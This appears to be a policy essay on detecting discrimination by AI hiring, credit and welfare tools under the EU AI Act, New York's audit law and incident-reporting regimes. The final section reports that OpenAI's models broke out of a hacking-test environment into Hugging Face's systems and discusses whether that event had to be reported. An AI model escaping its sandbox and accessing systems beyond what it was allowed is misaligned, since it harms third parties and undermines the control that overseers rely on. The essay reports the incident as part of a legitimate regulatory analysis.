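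The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These involved rules on matters such as audit quality, auditor independence and where employers posted the results, and none establishes that a tool discriminated. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits. Neither figure therefore covers employers that should have published an audit and didn't.

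The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, as Timko and Schmidt report, and promised to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Rejected applicants rarely know what the tool did, so relying on their complaints is a poor way to enforce an audit law.

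Enforcement may now be getting stronger. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

New York's experience is good evidence that a duty to audit achieves little if nobody checks who has complied. It's weaker evidence against repeated audits in general, because the law was barely enforced in its first two years.

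### Audits and data access for large platforms

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the EU's Digital Services Act also requires independent audits. The requirement covers very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must pay for an audit at least once a year and publish the report. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, including assessing and reducing systemic risks to fundamental rights. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform must explain within a month how it will respond.

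The Act limits the auditor's ties to the platform. An audit firm can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year, can't sell it any in the following year, and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row. The firm's fee can't depend on the result. But the platform still chooses the firm, which mostly checks compliance with legal duties rather than looking for particular cases of discrimination.

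Researchers can look for those cases themselves. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers obtain a platform's internal data to study systemic risks, and Article 40(12) covers data that is already publicly accessible. Berendt and colleagues explain that platforms had restricted or refused such access for years, and that the Act was meant to set standard procedures so that access no longer depended on the platforms' goodwill. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

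Data access avoids one weakness of a commissioned audit, because the person who chooses the question doesn't work for the platform. A researcher could ask whether a platform shows job advertisements to fewer women than men, even if no auditor had thought of it. But researchers have to apply for access, and studies can take years, so this works better for finding overlooked harms than for catching new ones quickly. Access would also be harder to arrange for hiring software, because a hiring vendor's data is scattered among its customers, while a large platform holds most of the relevant data itself.

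### Cost, independence and the wait between audits

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that their lightest audit of a leading AI developer might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that the most thorough ones could cost several million dollars a year. Auditing a hiring tool should cost much less, since the auditor examines one product and mostly compares outcomes. Even at $300,000 a year, a vendor with 100 customers would pay $3,000 per customer, but a vendor with five would pay $60,000 each, so a flat requirement would favour large companies. An authority could instead audit a random fifth of small vendors each year, though some faults would then last much longer.

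Independence is harder to secure. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor in New York passed tools even when demographic data was missing for most applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, avoid depending on a single client and observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't rely on the companies being audited. Vendors could, for example, pay into a common fund from which an authority hires the auditors. Vendors would then no longer choose their auditors, which seems more useful than requiring further disclosure.

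There may not be enough qualified auditors. Only 11 carried out the New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and three of them produced more than half of the reports. Brundage and colleagues address a similar shortage, made worse because many experts own shares in the companies they would audit. They propose letting a lead auditor with no such shares hire specialists for narrow tasks. Most audits of hiring or welfare tools require less technical knowledge of AI, but they require people who understand equality law and statistics. Compulsory audits would create a market for that work, but if a regulator introduced them too quickly, many might be poor.

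Finally, a violation can begin the day after an audit ends. If the 100 lenders' shared tool develops a three-point gap, minority applicants lose about 150 approvals a month. Yearly audits that always detected the gap would find it after six months on average, after about 900 lost approvals. Quarterly audits would reduce the loss to about 225. If the provider honestly runs its own daily test, which takes about 17 days to detect the gap, the loss would be about 85.

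An auditor can therefore help a lot by checking the provider's monitoring. It could add a three-point gap to a copy of last year's data and see whether the alarm goes off within a few weeks. It should also read the log of past alarms and ask what the staff did about each one, since a working alarm doesn't help rejected applicants if the provider ignores it.

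## The case for detection by affected people and rights bodies

Providers and auditors look for faults in a product, while human rights lawyers start from the person the product has wronged. A provider might treat a three-point gap in shortlisting rates between groups as a defect and reduce it in the next release, but that doesn't help the applicants who have already missed the shortlist because of it.

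On this view, the people harmed by an AI system and the bodies that enforce their rights should be able to demand the evidence and take it to court. They shouldn't have to wait for the company that caused the harm, or an auditor it pays, to discover a violation. They may also notice things that the provider doesn't measure. For example, a welfare claimant may know that nobody asked her to explain her irregular earnings.

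The AI Act partly reflects this view. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act*, 2026), law professor Marion Ho-Dac describes the Act as a hybrid of product safety and human rights law. For example, under Article 82, a market surveillance authority that finds a risk to fundamental rights must make the company address it, even if the system complies with the Act. The authority must first consult the relevant rights bodies. A company therefore can't rely on passing its audit, but somebody has to bring the problem to the authority's attention.

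### One refused claim, step by step

Suppose a cleaner applies for housing benefit in June 2028. The welfare office's new tool gives her a high fraud score because she works irregular hours, which are more common in her ethnic minority. A caseworker accepts the score and refuses the claim.

She first has to learn that the office used AI. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. A recital adds that deployers should also mention the right to an explanation. In practice, the notice may be one line on a form she filled in weeks earlier. She may get no notice if the provider has classed the tool as not high-risk. If the tool is old enough to qualify for the Act's grace period, the office has until August 2030 to comply.

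Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, she can then ask the office for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She can do so only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a caseworker made the final decision, as long as the decision was based on the system's output. If data protection law already gives her a right to an explanation, she must use that right instead.

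In 2025, the Court of Justice clarified the data protection right in the case of a woman whom an algorithm had rated too poor a credit risk for a phone contract. It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), argues that explanations under Article 86 should meet the same standard, so that people can recognise a violation and decide whether to complain.

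The office could reply that the caseworker reached her own view, or that another law restricts what it may reveal about fraud checks. Article 86 also sets no deadline for an answer, while claimants often have only a month or so to appeal. A good explanation might show that irregular hours raised the cleaner's score and that the caseworker never opened her payslips. That could help the cleaner argue that she was denied a fair hearing, but it wouldn't show how the tool treated other members of her minority.

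She can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. Complaints "shall be taken into account" in market surveillance (Springlex, 2024), but the article doesn't entitle her to a decision on her own case, let alone to the benefit. Data protection law gives her more, because she can go to court if the data protection authority ignores her complaint or doesn't report on it within three months. The European Commission's *Recital 170* gives the lawmakers' reasoning, which is that EU and national law already provide effective remedies. The new complaint adds to these.

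The cleaner may struggle to tell which authority should receive her complaint. The AI Office has its own online tool, but PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that it accepts only complaints about systems under the office's sole supervision. Complainants must identify themselves, and the office can forward a complaint to a rights body if they consent. A complaint about the provider probably belongs with the AI Office if the provider built the welfare tool on its own general-purpose model, but the cleaner is unlikely to know who made the model. A complaint that the welfare office never told her about the tool belongs with a national authority.

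An equality body could look into the disparity, and a data protection authority could look into how her data was used. EU equality law covers discrimination based on ethnic origin and sex in social security, but it covers disability and age only in employment. If the tool had marked her down for gaps in work caused by a disability, she would have to rely mostly on national law.

Finally, she can go to court. If she appeals and the office gives in, she gets her benefit, but the tool keeps scoring everyone else the same way. If she sues for discrimination, she needs enough evidence to shift the burden of proof to the office. During the negotiations on the Act, Equinet (2023), the European network of equality bodies, supported information rights that would help people shift that burden.

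Suing as a group would spread the cost and could reveal the pattern. The EU's Representative Actions Directive lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers, and it covers breaches of the AI Act. This could help borrowers rejected by a bank's tool. It probably wouldn't help the cleaner or a rejected job applicant, because neither deals with a trader as a consumer. Data protection law lets people ask a non-profit organisation to act for them, and some countries allow wider group claims.

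Some people drop out at each step towards a complaint. Suppose the tool violates the rights of 1,000 claimants, and 80% of them notice that the office used AI. If a fifth of those ask for an explanation, a quarter of those who ask recognise a possible violation, and half of those complain, there will be 20 complaints. One complaint could be enough to start an investigation, but if the 20 go to different authorities, each authority may treat the ones it receives as isolated grievances.

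### What rights bodies can demand

An equality body that receives several of these complaints could see what they have in common, but it needs evidence from the office and the provider. Article 77 helps public bodies that enforce fundamental rights obtain that evidence, and the 2026 amendments changed how they do so.

| | Original 2024 text | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the body asks | Anyone who holds the documents, while informing the market surveillance authority | The market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary |
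| What it can obtain | Documentation on Annex III systems | Information and documentation, not limited to Annex III systems |
| Format | Accessible language and format | Accessible language, in machine-readable electronic form |
| Speed | No deadline | "Without undue delay" |
| Testing | The authority must organise a test if the documentation is insufficient | Unchanged |

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 77 was due to apply, so nobody could see how its original version worked.

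The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union presented the change as a way to strengthen cooperation. The market surveillance authority and the rights bodies must now assist each other and exchange information. A practical argument for the change is that a provider selling across the EU could otherwise receive dozens of overlapping requests, since Ireland alone has designated nine bodies under Article 77. The authority may also already have the documents, and staff who understand them. Rights bodies keep any powers they have under other laws. For example, a data protection authority can still order the welfare office to hand over information about how it uses personal data.

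Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, opposed the change in a joint statement. The statement is attached to *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), a submission to the Senate by the Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens. The networks warned that the authority could delay or filter information, and that rights bodies would depend on its capacity and willingness to act. They also saw a possible conflict with a 2024 directive that entitles equality bodies to the information they need to establish whether discrimination has occurred.

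The clause on other powers addresses much of this objection, but it preserves only powers that a body already has. An equality body that can already demand documents from companies under national law loses little, but one that can't would have gained that power from the original Article 77 and must now go through the authority. EDRi and its partners expect this to cause the most trouble with sensitive systems, such as those the police and migration authorities use.

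The harm from the change will depend largely on how fast the authorities respond. If minority applicants lose 150 approvals a month because of the 100 lenders' shared tool, they would lose about 450 more during a three-month wait for documents. In its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) called for national rules on maximum response times. It also asked authorities to tell rights bodies about possible risks before deciding whether to open a formal evaluation. IHREC opposed making the authority a gatekeeper, but suggested a single national channel for notifications to avoid duplicate requests.

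The EU's data protection authorities took a similar position on the amendments as a whole. They supported simplifying the Act, provided that this didn't lower the protection of fundamental rights (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

### Whether equality bodies have the means

Two EU directives from 2024 set minimum standards for equality bodies, including independence, enough staff and money, and adequate powers to investigate. Member states had until 19 June 2026 to put them into national law. In July, the European Commission opened infringement procedures against 22 of the 27 member states for not notifying it of full implementation, according to *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*.

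Equality bodies in those 22 countries may still have some powers, since older national laws may already meet some of the standards. But they can't all count on the investigative powers that are supposed to make up for the loss of direct access under Article 77. The procedures are also at an early stage. As the European Network on Independent Living explains in *The EU takes legal action against Member States*, the Commission can follow its first letter with a formal opinion and then take a country to court, though most cases end before that.

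Money may matter as much as legal powers. An equality body with good lawyers but no statistician could obtain a year of the welfare office's records and still be unable to establish a disparity. IHREC pointed out that Article 77 gives equality bodies new work, including involvement in technical tests, and that governments must fund it. Little public data exists on how many of these bodies' staff work on AI or how many AI cases they handle, so it's hard to tell how close they are to being able to do this work.

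### What the database and impact assessments add

Rights bodies also need to know which systems are in use. Providers must enter most Annex III systems in an EU database, and public authorities must register the ones they use. Most entries are public, but those on policing and migration are in a restricted section that rights bodies can't access directly. IHREC therefore wants market surveillance authorities to give rights bodies summaries or redacted material.

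An adviser helping the cleaner could use the database to identify the tool's provider and find other welfare offices that use it. If the tool discriminates at one office, an equality body would know which others to check. But the database doesn't contain outcome rates, so nobody could discover a disparity from it alone.

The 2026 amendments reduced what the EU database contains about systems that their providers have classified as not high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this for an Annex III system if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring database entries for these systems. Parliament and the Council kept the entries but removed the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. An entry must still name the legal condition the provider relies on.

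The European Center for Not-for-profit Law's *AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that meaningful scrutiny is difficult without the two fields. EDRi's April open letter, *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026), objected that providers have the information readily available. The lawmakers considered the shorter entry more proportionate because providers must still document their assessment and national authorities can ask for it.

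The critics have the better argument. A provider has to write down its reasons anyway and presumably knows where it sells its product, so the change saves it very little work. But an equality body in Portugal can no longer tell from the database whether a self-exempted tool is available there. The cleaner's tool shouldn't qualify for the exemption, because it profiles individuals and the Act treats Annex III systems that do so as high-risk. However, the provider makes the first decision, and outsiders now have less information to challenge a wrong decision.

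The welfare office itself must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the tool. Under Article 27, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers are therefore exempt. The office must describe how and how often it will use the tool, whom the tool is likely to affect, the specific risks, and its plans for human oversight and for dealing with harm. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority, and public bodies must also put a summary in the database.

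An investigator could later compare these plans with what happened. Suppose the office wrote that caseworkers would read every file and would probably overrule about one flag in five. If they now overrule one in fifty, the investigator has good reason to ask why. The assessment would be much less useful if the office had promised only "appropriate human oversight".

The office must update the assessment if it considers that any part has changed or gone out of date. This duty is a weak way to detect violations because the office has to notice the change first. If fraud flags for one minority rise from 10% to 16%, the written assessment may still look right, and Article 27 doesn't require the office to review it at fixed intervals.

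Gill-Pedro (2025) argues in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that Article 27 sets only a minimum and that public authorities can carry out more extensive assessments. If he is right, a country could require its welfare offices to update their assessments every year and include the share of claimants flagged in each group.

The 2026 amendments also let deployers reuse relevant parts of their data protection impact assessments. EDRi worries that some will use this as a shortcut and neglect other rights, such as the right to a fair hearing. ECNL had recommended cross-references to avoid duplicate work and notes that deployers must still assess the impact on fundamental rights.

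### Finding violations that nobody complains about

The main objection to relying on affected people is that they can't complain about violations they can't see. New York received two complaints in two years, which suggests that this is a serious problem. The three main proposals for dealing with it are to test systems when rights bodies request it, let organisations file complaints, and give people explanations without their having to ask.

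Testing is the most promising option because it doesn't depend on a victim coming forward. If the documentation isn't enough to establish whether a high-risk system has infringed fundamental rights, a rights body can send the market surveillance authority a reasoned request for a test. The authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the rights body. For the welfare tool, the two bodies could compare how often it flagged claimants from each ethnic group over the past year and how many of those flags were wrong.

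IHREC proposes treating documentation as insufficient whenever a rights body can't understand it or it lacks important facts, such as error rates by protected characteristic or the results of monitoring after sale. This reading would remove some of the provider's incentive to avoid measuring disparities, since failing to measure them would give the equality body grounds to have somebody else do it. However, the Act doesn't say this explicitly, and an authority short of staff could argue that a "reasonable time" allows a long delay.

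An equality body can sometimes go to court without a complainant. In 2008 the Court of Justice ruled on a case that Belgium's equality body had brought against Feryn, a company whose director had said publicly that it wouldn't hire immigrants. The Court held that there could be discrimination even without an identifiable victim, and that countries may let equality bodies sue without one. In a similar case about a hiring tool, the equality body would need test results as evidence because there would be no public statement to rely on.

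Organisations can also base complaints on many people's experiences. Latvijas Banka points out that public-interest groups can use the AI Office's complaints tool. An advice centre that sees 50 refused claims might notice that most involve irregular hours and that many of the claimants belong to the same minority. This wouldn't prove discrimination, because people who go to advice centres aren't typical of everyone whose claim is refused, but it would give an equality body a specific question to investigate.

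BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. If a deployer refuses, BEUC would require it to give reasons within a short, fixed time. In the earlier example, a fifth of the people who knew about the tool asked for an explanation. If everyone received one and was as likely to act on it as those who asked, the 20 complaints would become 100. The real increase would probably be smaller, because people who ask are more likely to be suspicious already, and an office that has to write thousands of explanations may resort to stock phrases.

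People may also need help to use the explanation. In Austria, the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center (2025) wrote a manual on Article 86 for the social affairs ministry, with an information sheet for consumers. Once an investigation had found that an office's tool discriminated, the office could go further. It has the address of everyone it refused, so it could write to them and offer to reconsider their claims.

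## Which violations must be reported

A welfare office can write to everyone it wrongly refused benefits only after someone discovers what its AI tool did. Under the AI Act, authorities learn of violations mostly through serious-incident reports from companies. The Act's wording suggests that a provider must report even a single unlawful refusal, but the Commission's draft guidance would limit the duty to large-scale violations.

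### What counts as serious

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it causes one of four results, whether directly or indirectly:

- (a) a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) an infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

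The word "serious" appears in (a), (b) and (d) but not in (c). A recital in Springlex's copy of the Act omits it in the same place, so the omission is probably deliberate. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council changed other definitions in Article 3 but not this one. Read literally, the definition therefore makes any infringement of an obligation that protects fundamental rights a serious incident, as long as an incident or malfunction of the system led to it.

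In its draft guidance of September 2025, the European Commission acknowledges that point (c) doesn't include the word "serious". But it reasons that Article 73 applies only to serious incidents, so providers should read point (c) narrowly and report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The draft doesn't give a number for "large scale".

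The European Commission does not appear to have finalised its draft guidance on reporting serious incidents. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. However, the Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments still listed the guidance as under preparation, and the Commission's consultation page offers only the draft. Even final guidance wouldn't bind the courts, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

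### Three cases under two readings

Suppose a hiring tool counts maternity leave as unemployment, and an employer rejects a woman because of her low score. At a small chain of care homes, forty women miss out on an interview because of the same fault. Suppose also that a bank's credit model uses applicants' postcodes, as its designers intended, and turns down most people from neighbourhoods where a minority lives.

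| Case | Literal reading of the Act | Draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One woman rejected because of maternity leave | Reportable if the rejection was unlawful | Not reportable |
| Forty women rejected at one small employer | Reportable if the rejections were unlawful | Probably not reportable |
| Postcode model that excludes a minority | Reportable if a design that works as intended can cause an "incident" | Reportable according to the examples, but not according to the definition of an incident |

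To explain indirect causation, the European Commission's draft gives the example of a credit-scoring system that wrongly flags one person as unreliable, so that a lender refuses a loan. The example illustrates only how a system can cause harm. Because the large-scale threshold comes later in the draft, a provider could easily misread the example as meaning that it must report a single refusal.

A mistaken refusal isn't necessarily unlawful either. A bank that refuses a loan because its tool misread the applicant's salary has made an error without discriminating. But EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and a wrong credit score is arguably inaccurate data. The literal reading could therefore make many ordinary errors count as serious incidents.

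In the care-home case, whether the fault must be reported depends on who counts the rejections. If the tool has 100 similar customers, the fault may have denied 4,000 women an interview, but each employer sees only its own 40. Once the provider traces the fault to the tool, it knows that the problem is large and should report it even under the draft. But the provider may never hear of the problem, because an employer that reads the draft may decide that 40 rejections aren't a serious incident and invite the women to interview without telling the provider. The employer might still have to warn the provider under its separate duty about risks to fundamental rights, but only if it realises that the fault is such a risk.

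### Systems that discriminate as designed

The postcode model fits neither the European Commission's draft description of an incident nor its description of a malfunction, regardless of scale, because its designers chose to use postcodes. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and a malfunction as a function that doesn't perform as intended or a failure to achieve the performance that the provider stated in the technical documentation.

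Yet the draft's examples of reportable infringements include four systems that could all be working as planned. One is a credit-scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods, and another is almost identical to the bank's postcode model. A third cuts power to poor areas first because it uses a proxy for household income, and a fourth delays replacing water pipes because it uses a variable correlated with the ethnicity of a neighbourhood.

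A provider could argue that the examples fit the definition because it planned to use postcodes but didn't plan to exclude anyone. The exclusion would then be "unexpected system behaviour", which the draft lists as a possible incident. This argument works if the provider never checked the effect. But if the provider saw in testing that the model rejected most applicants from minority neighbourhoods, and sold it anyway, the exclusion isn't unexpected. A provider that knowingly sold a discriminatory model would therefore have a better excuse for not reporting than one that did so by accident.

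The technical documentation doesn't solve this, because a provider would have to report unequal approval rates as a malfunction only if it had promised equal ones.

The OECD, whose definitions the draft quotes in a footnote, avoids the problem by counting an event, a circumstance or a series of events as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. "Use" covers a postcode model that works as designed, and "series of events" covers forty rejections with a common cause.

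The OECD also has a separate category of serious incidents, which includes a violation of human rights or a breach of rights-protecting law only if it is serious. The Act's point (c) uses the OECD's wording for ordinary incidents but appears under the heading of serious ones, so both sides can cite the OECD. The OECD definitions give either side little support, because they were published in May 2024, after negotiators had agreed the text of the Act.

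The same footnotes quote the EU's definition of a medical-device incident, which includes any undesirable side-effect. A drug pump or a credit model can have side-effects without malfunctioning. The final guidance could therefore keep its neighbourhood examples and drop the requirement of an unplanned deviation.

Until then, Article 20 of the Act partly fills the gap. A provider that learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to fundamental rights must immediately investigate and inform the authority, even if nothing has malfunctioned. But the article sets no deadline in days, and a provider could argue that the risk is acceptable for a credit model.

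### Arguments for a narrow duty

The literal reading covers even minor violations. Much of EU data protection law exists to protect a fundamental right, so if a software fault stopped a hiring tool from displaying its privacy notice for an afternoon, the provider might have to file the same kind of report as for a death. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have wanted this.

The European Commission argues that a threshold filters out incidents that require no action from the authorities. Suppose high-risk systems in one country make ten million decisions a year, and one in 1,000 leads to a suspected infringement. Applied literally, without a threshold, the rule would produce 10,000 reports a year, or about 190 a week. If each takes two hours to read, the authority would need about 12 full-time staff for that alone. Having to read so many minor cases could also make the authority miss the seven-day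 deadline for acting on a major one.

Reporting would burden companies too. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) warns of overlapping duties and reporting fatigue. A bank may already have to report a single fault to both its financial regulator and its data protection authority. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised the definition's vague terms. A company that can't tell what it must report may report everything to protect itself, making it hard for the authority to see which reports matter.

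A provider usually knows whether somebody died, but it may not know whether a right was infringed. For example, rejecting a job applicant may be lawful or unlawful depending on the employer's reasons. If the provider reports an infringement, it may in effect be accusing its own customer of breaking the law. It will rarely have enough evidence to do so from one rejected applicant, but a pattern across many gives it something to examine.

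These are good reasons for some filter, but weaker reasons for one based on the number of victims. A "large scale" threshold also doesn't remove the uncertainty that companies complain about, because a provider with forty known victims would have to guess whether forty is enough.

### Arguments for a broad duty

The draft lists early warning as the first aim of incident reporting, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns. If providers had to report a violation only once it was large, the warning would come late, and the provider would decide what counts as large. Under a broad rule, the authority sees the small cases too and decides which ones to ignore.

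A threshold based on numbers also gives small groups the least protection. Suppose the final guidance set it at 100 people. The 100 lenders' shared tool, whose three-point gap means about 150 fewer approvals a month for minority applicants, would reach the threshold in about three weeks. A retailer's tool that rejected every wheelchair user would take more than 12 years if eight applied each year.

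Providers also wouldn't have to report a severe infringement that affects only one person, because the draft requires an infringement to be both significant and large-scale. Suppose a police face-recognition system wrongly identifies a man, and he spends a month in jail. The provider wouldn't have to report the error, though it would if the error had put him in hospital, because the draft counts hospitalisation as serious harm to health. A month in jail is at least as bad as many hospital stays. If the draft required an infringement to be either significant or large-scale, it would cover the man in jail without covering a privacy notice that was missing for an afternoon.

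The structure of the Act also counts against the draft. The reporting deadline already depends on scale, since providers have two days to report a widespread infringement instead of the usual 15. If the duty to report also depended on scale, the 15-day deadline for rights infringements would apply only to those that were large but not widespread across countries, which is a possible but odd reading.

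Banks, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of medical devices already report other incidents under other laws, so the AI Act requires many of them to report only the rights infringements covered by point (c). Injury reports are unlikely to show a medical-device regulator that a triage tool gives patients of one ethnicity less privacy than others. If the AI Act's threshold excludes such a case, it might not be reported to any authority.

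The best-known argument for a broad reporting duty is that reports of small cases can together reveal a pattern. Suppose 100 employers each find one woman whom the same hiring tool rejected because of maternity leave. Each employer sees an isolated mistake, but an official with all 100 reports could quickly recognise the fault in the tool. If employers and providers reported only cases with at least 50 victims, the official would receive none of these reports.

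But someone has to combine the reports, because providers report to the country where the incident occurred. If the employers are spread evenly over 20 countries, each authority receives five reports. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission is the obvious place to combine them, but the draft's section on the Commission's own role is a single line about an alert system. Analysts would also need to know how widely each tool is used, because 20 reports about a tool with ten customers are more worrying than 50 about a tool with 100.

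### Breach notices, faulty devices and near misses

Among other reporting systems, EU data protection law comes closest to a broad duty to report. An organisation must notify its data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The law sets no minimum number of victims, so a clinic that emails one patient's test results to a stranger may have to notify. The European authorities surveyed by DLA Piper received an average of 363 notifications a day in the year to January 2025, or about 132,000 in total.

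Data protection authorities have run this system since 2018, so a six-figure number of reports doesn't by itself make a broad reporting duty unworkable. That doesn't mean they investigate most of the notices. A breach is also easier to recognise than discrimination, since a clinic, for example, knows when an email has gone to the wrong address.

Breach law also imposes two duties that the AI Act's incident rules don't. Organisations must record every breach, including those too minor to notify, and the authority can inspect the record. They must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, whereas Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell a woman that she was denied an interview because a tool was faulty.

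EU medical-device law sets a higher threshold for harm than the AI Act, but it also requires manufacturers to report some near misses. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in health, whereas the AI Act covers only incidents that have led to harm. Under Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must also report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks. For serious incidents with a known common cause, authorities can agree to accept periodic summaries instead of individual reports.

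This model is attractive for hiring tools. A provider would log each minor case and report when cases became more frequent than expected. However, a discriminatory design might go unreported, because a tool that has rejected the same group at the same rate since its first day produces no increase. The provider would therefore also need to report when the frequency of cases exceeded a fixed limit.

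Summaries can hide problems from the public, as happened in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million medical device reports a year. In 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett revealed in Kaiser Health News that the FDA had let manufacturers send many of their reports to a database that the public couldn't see. In 2016, companies publicly reported 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, but nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went to the hidden database, where surgeons couldn't look them up. The FDA ended the programme after the revelations. If providers of AI systems send summaries to market surveillance authorities, equality bodies should see them too.

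Under-reporting can be severe even when many reports come in. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that staff were less likely to report the more serious ones. Even a broad rule might produce few reports, although defenders of a narrow rule tend to assume that companies will report whatever the law covers.

Aviation has dealt with this partly by making it safer to report. Since 1976, the US space agency NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, about 100,000 a year in recent years. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Because people choose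 whether to report, the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common it is, but one detailed report can be enough to identify a hazard such as a confusing runway sign.

Several reporting channels can also catch more violations than a single channel. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US reach the FAA's records. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten other systems contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. The 91% is probably far out of reach for discrimination, which is harder to notice than a collision. Having several sources should still help, because the applicant, the employer and the provider each hold different information about a rejection.

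### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, rail and pharmaceuticals. They distinguish between learning how to prevent future harm and holding somebody responsible for past harm. Few systems do both, because each aim calls for a different design. Many people will not report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that achieving both aims may require separate systems.

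The table applies their distinction to a discriminatory hiring tool.

| Feature | Suits learning | Suits accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Data scientists and recruiters, voluntarily | Providers and deployers, because the law requires it; rejected applicants |
| Who receives the report | A body that can't impose fines | The authority that enforces the law |
| What they report | Minor cases, near misses and suspicions | Severe or large violations |
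| Names | Confidential | Known to the authority |
| What happens next | Warnings to other users of the tool | Investigation, correction and penalties |

The draft guidance lists early warning and accountability as aims of Article 73, which uses one reporting channel for both. Providers must send their reports to the authority that can act against them. This weakens the case for simply adopting the literal reading, because companies that had to report every small infringement to that authority would have good reason to find very few.

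A confidential channel for minor cases could collect information that the formal reports miss. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights might be a suitable host, since it studies rights violations but can't punish them. Unlike a near miss in aviation, each unlawful rejection has a victim, a woman who is left without a job and may have a claim for compensation. The channel should therefore protect the identity of the employee who reports, but not excuse the company or keep the fault secret from the people it harmed.

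Colorado designed its reporting duty for accountability. Its 2024 AI law required deployers to notify the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering that their high-risk system had caused algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to warn the attorney general and their known customers of discrimination risks on a similar timetable. The definition of algorithmic discrimination covered unlawful treatment or impact that disfavoured an individual or a group, so one victim was enough. It didn't require a malfunction, so all three of the earlier cases would have counted if they were unlawful.

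The legislature later postponed the law from February to June 2026 while it reconsidered the contents, so the 2024 text is useful as a drafting model but not as a guide to Colorado's current law. Lawmakers can avoid the dispute over "incident" by naming discrimination directly, as that text does. But the deployer's duty began only when it discovered discrimination, so it had the same reason not to look for it.

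### OpenAI's report to the AI Office

Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty is already in force. The Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, so the Commission relies on a voluntary code of practice and its own guidelines to apply the term to models.

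The duty had an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an environment for testing their hacking skills and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that the Act required even this report. The Act leaves room for doubt because breaking into another company's computers isn't in itself one of the four results in Article 3(49).

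*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. About four months after the Hugging Face incident, the Commission was therefore still gathering basic facts, even though OpenAI had come forward.

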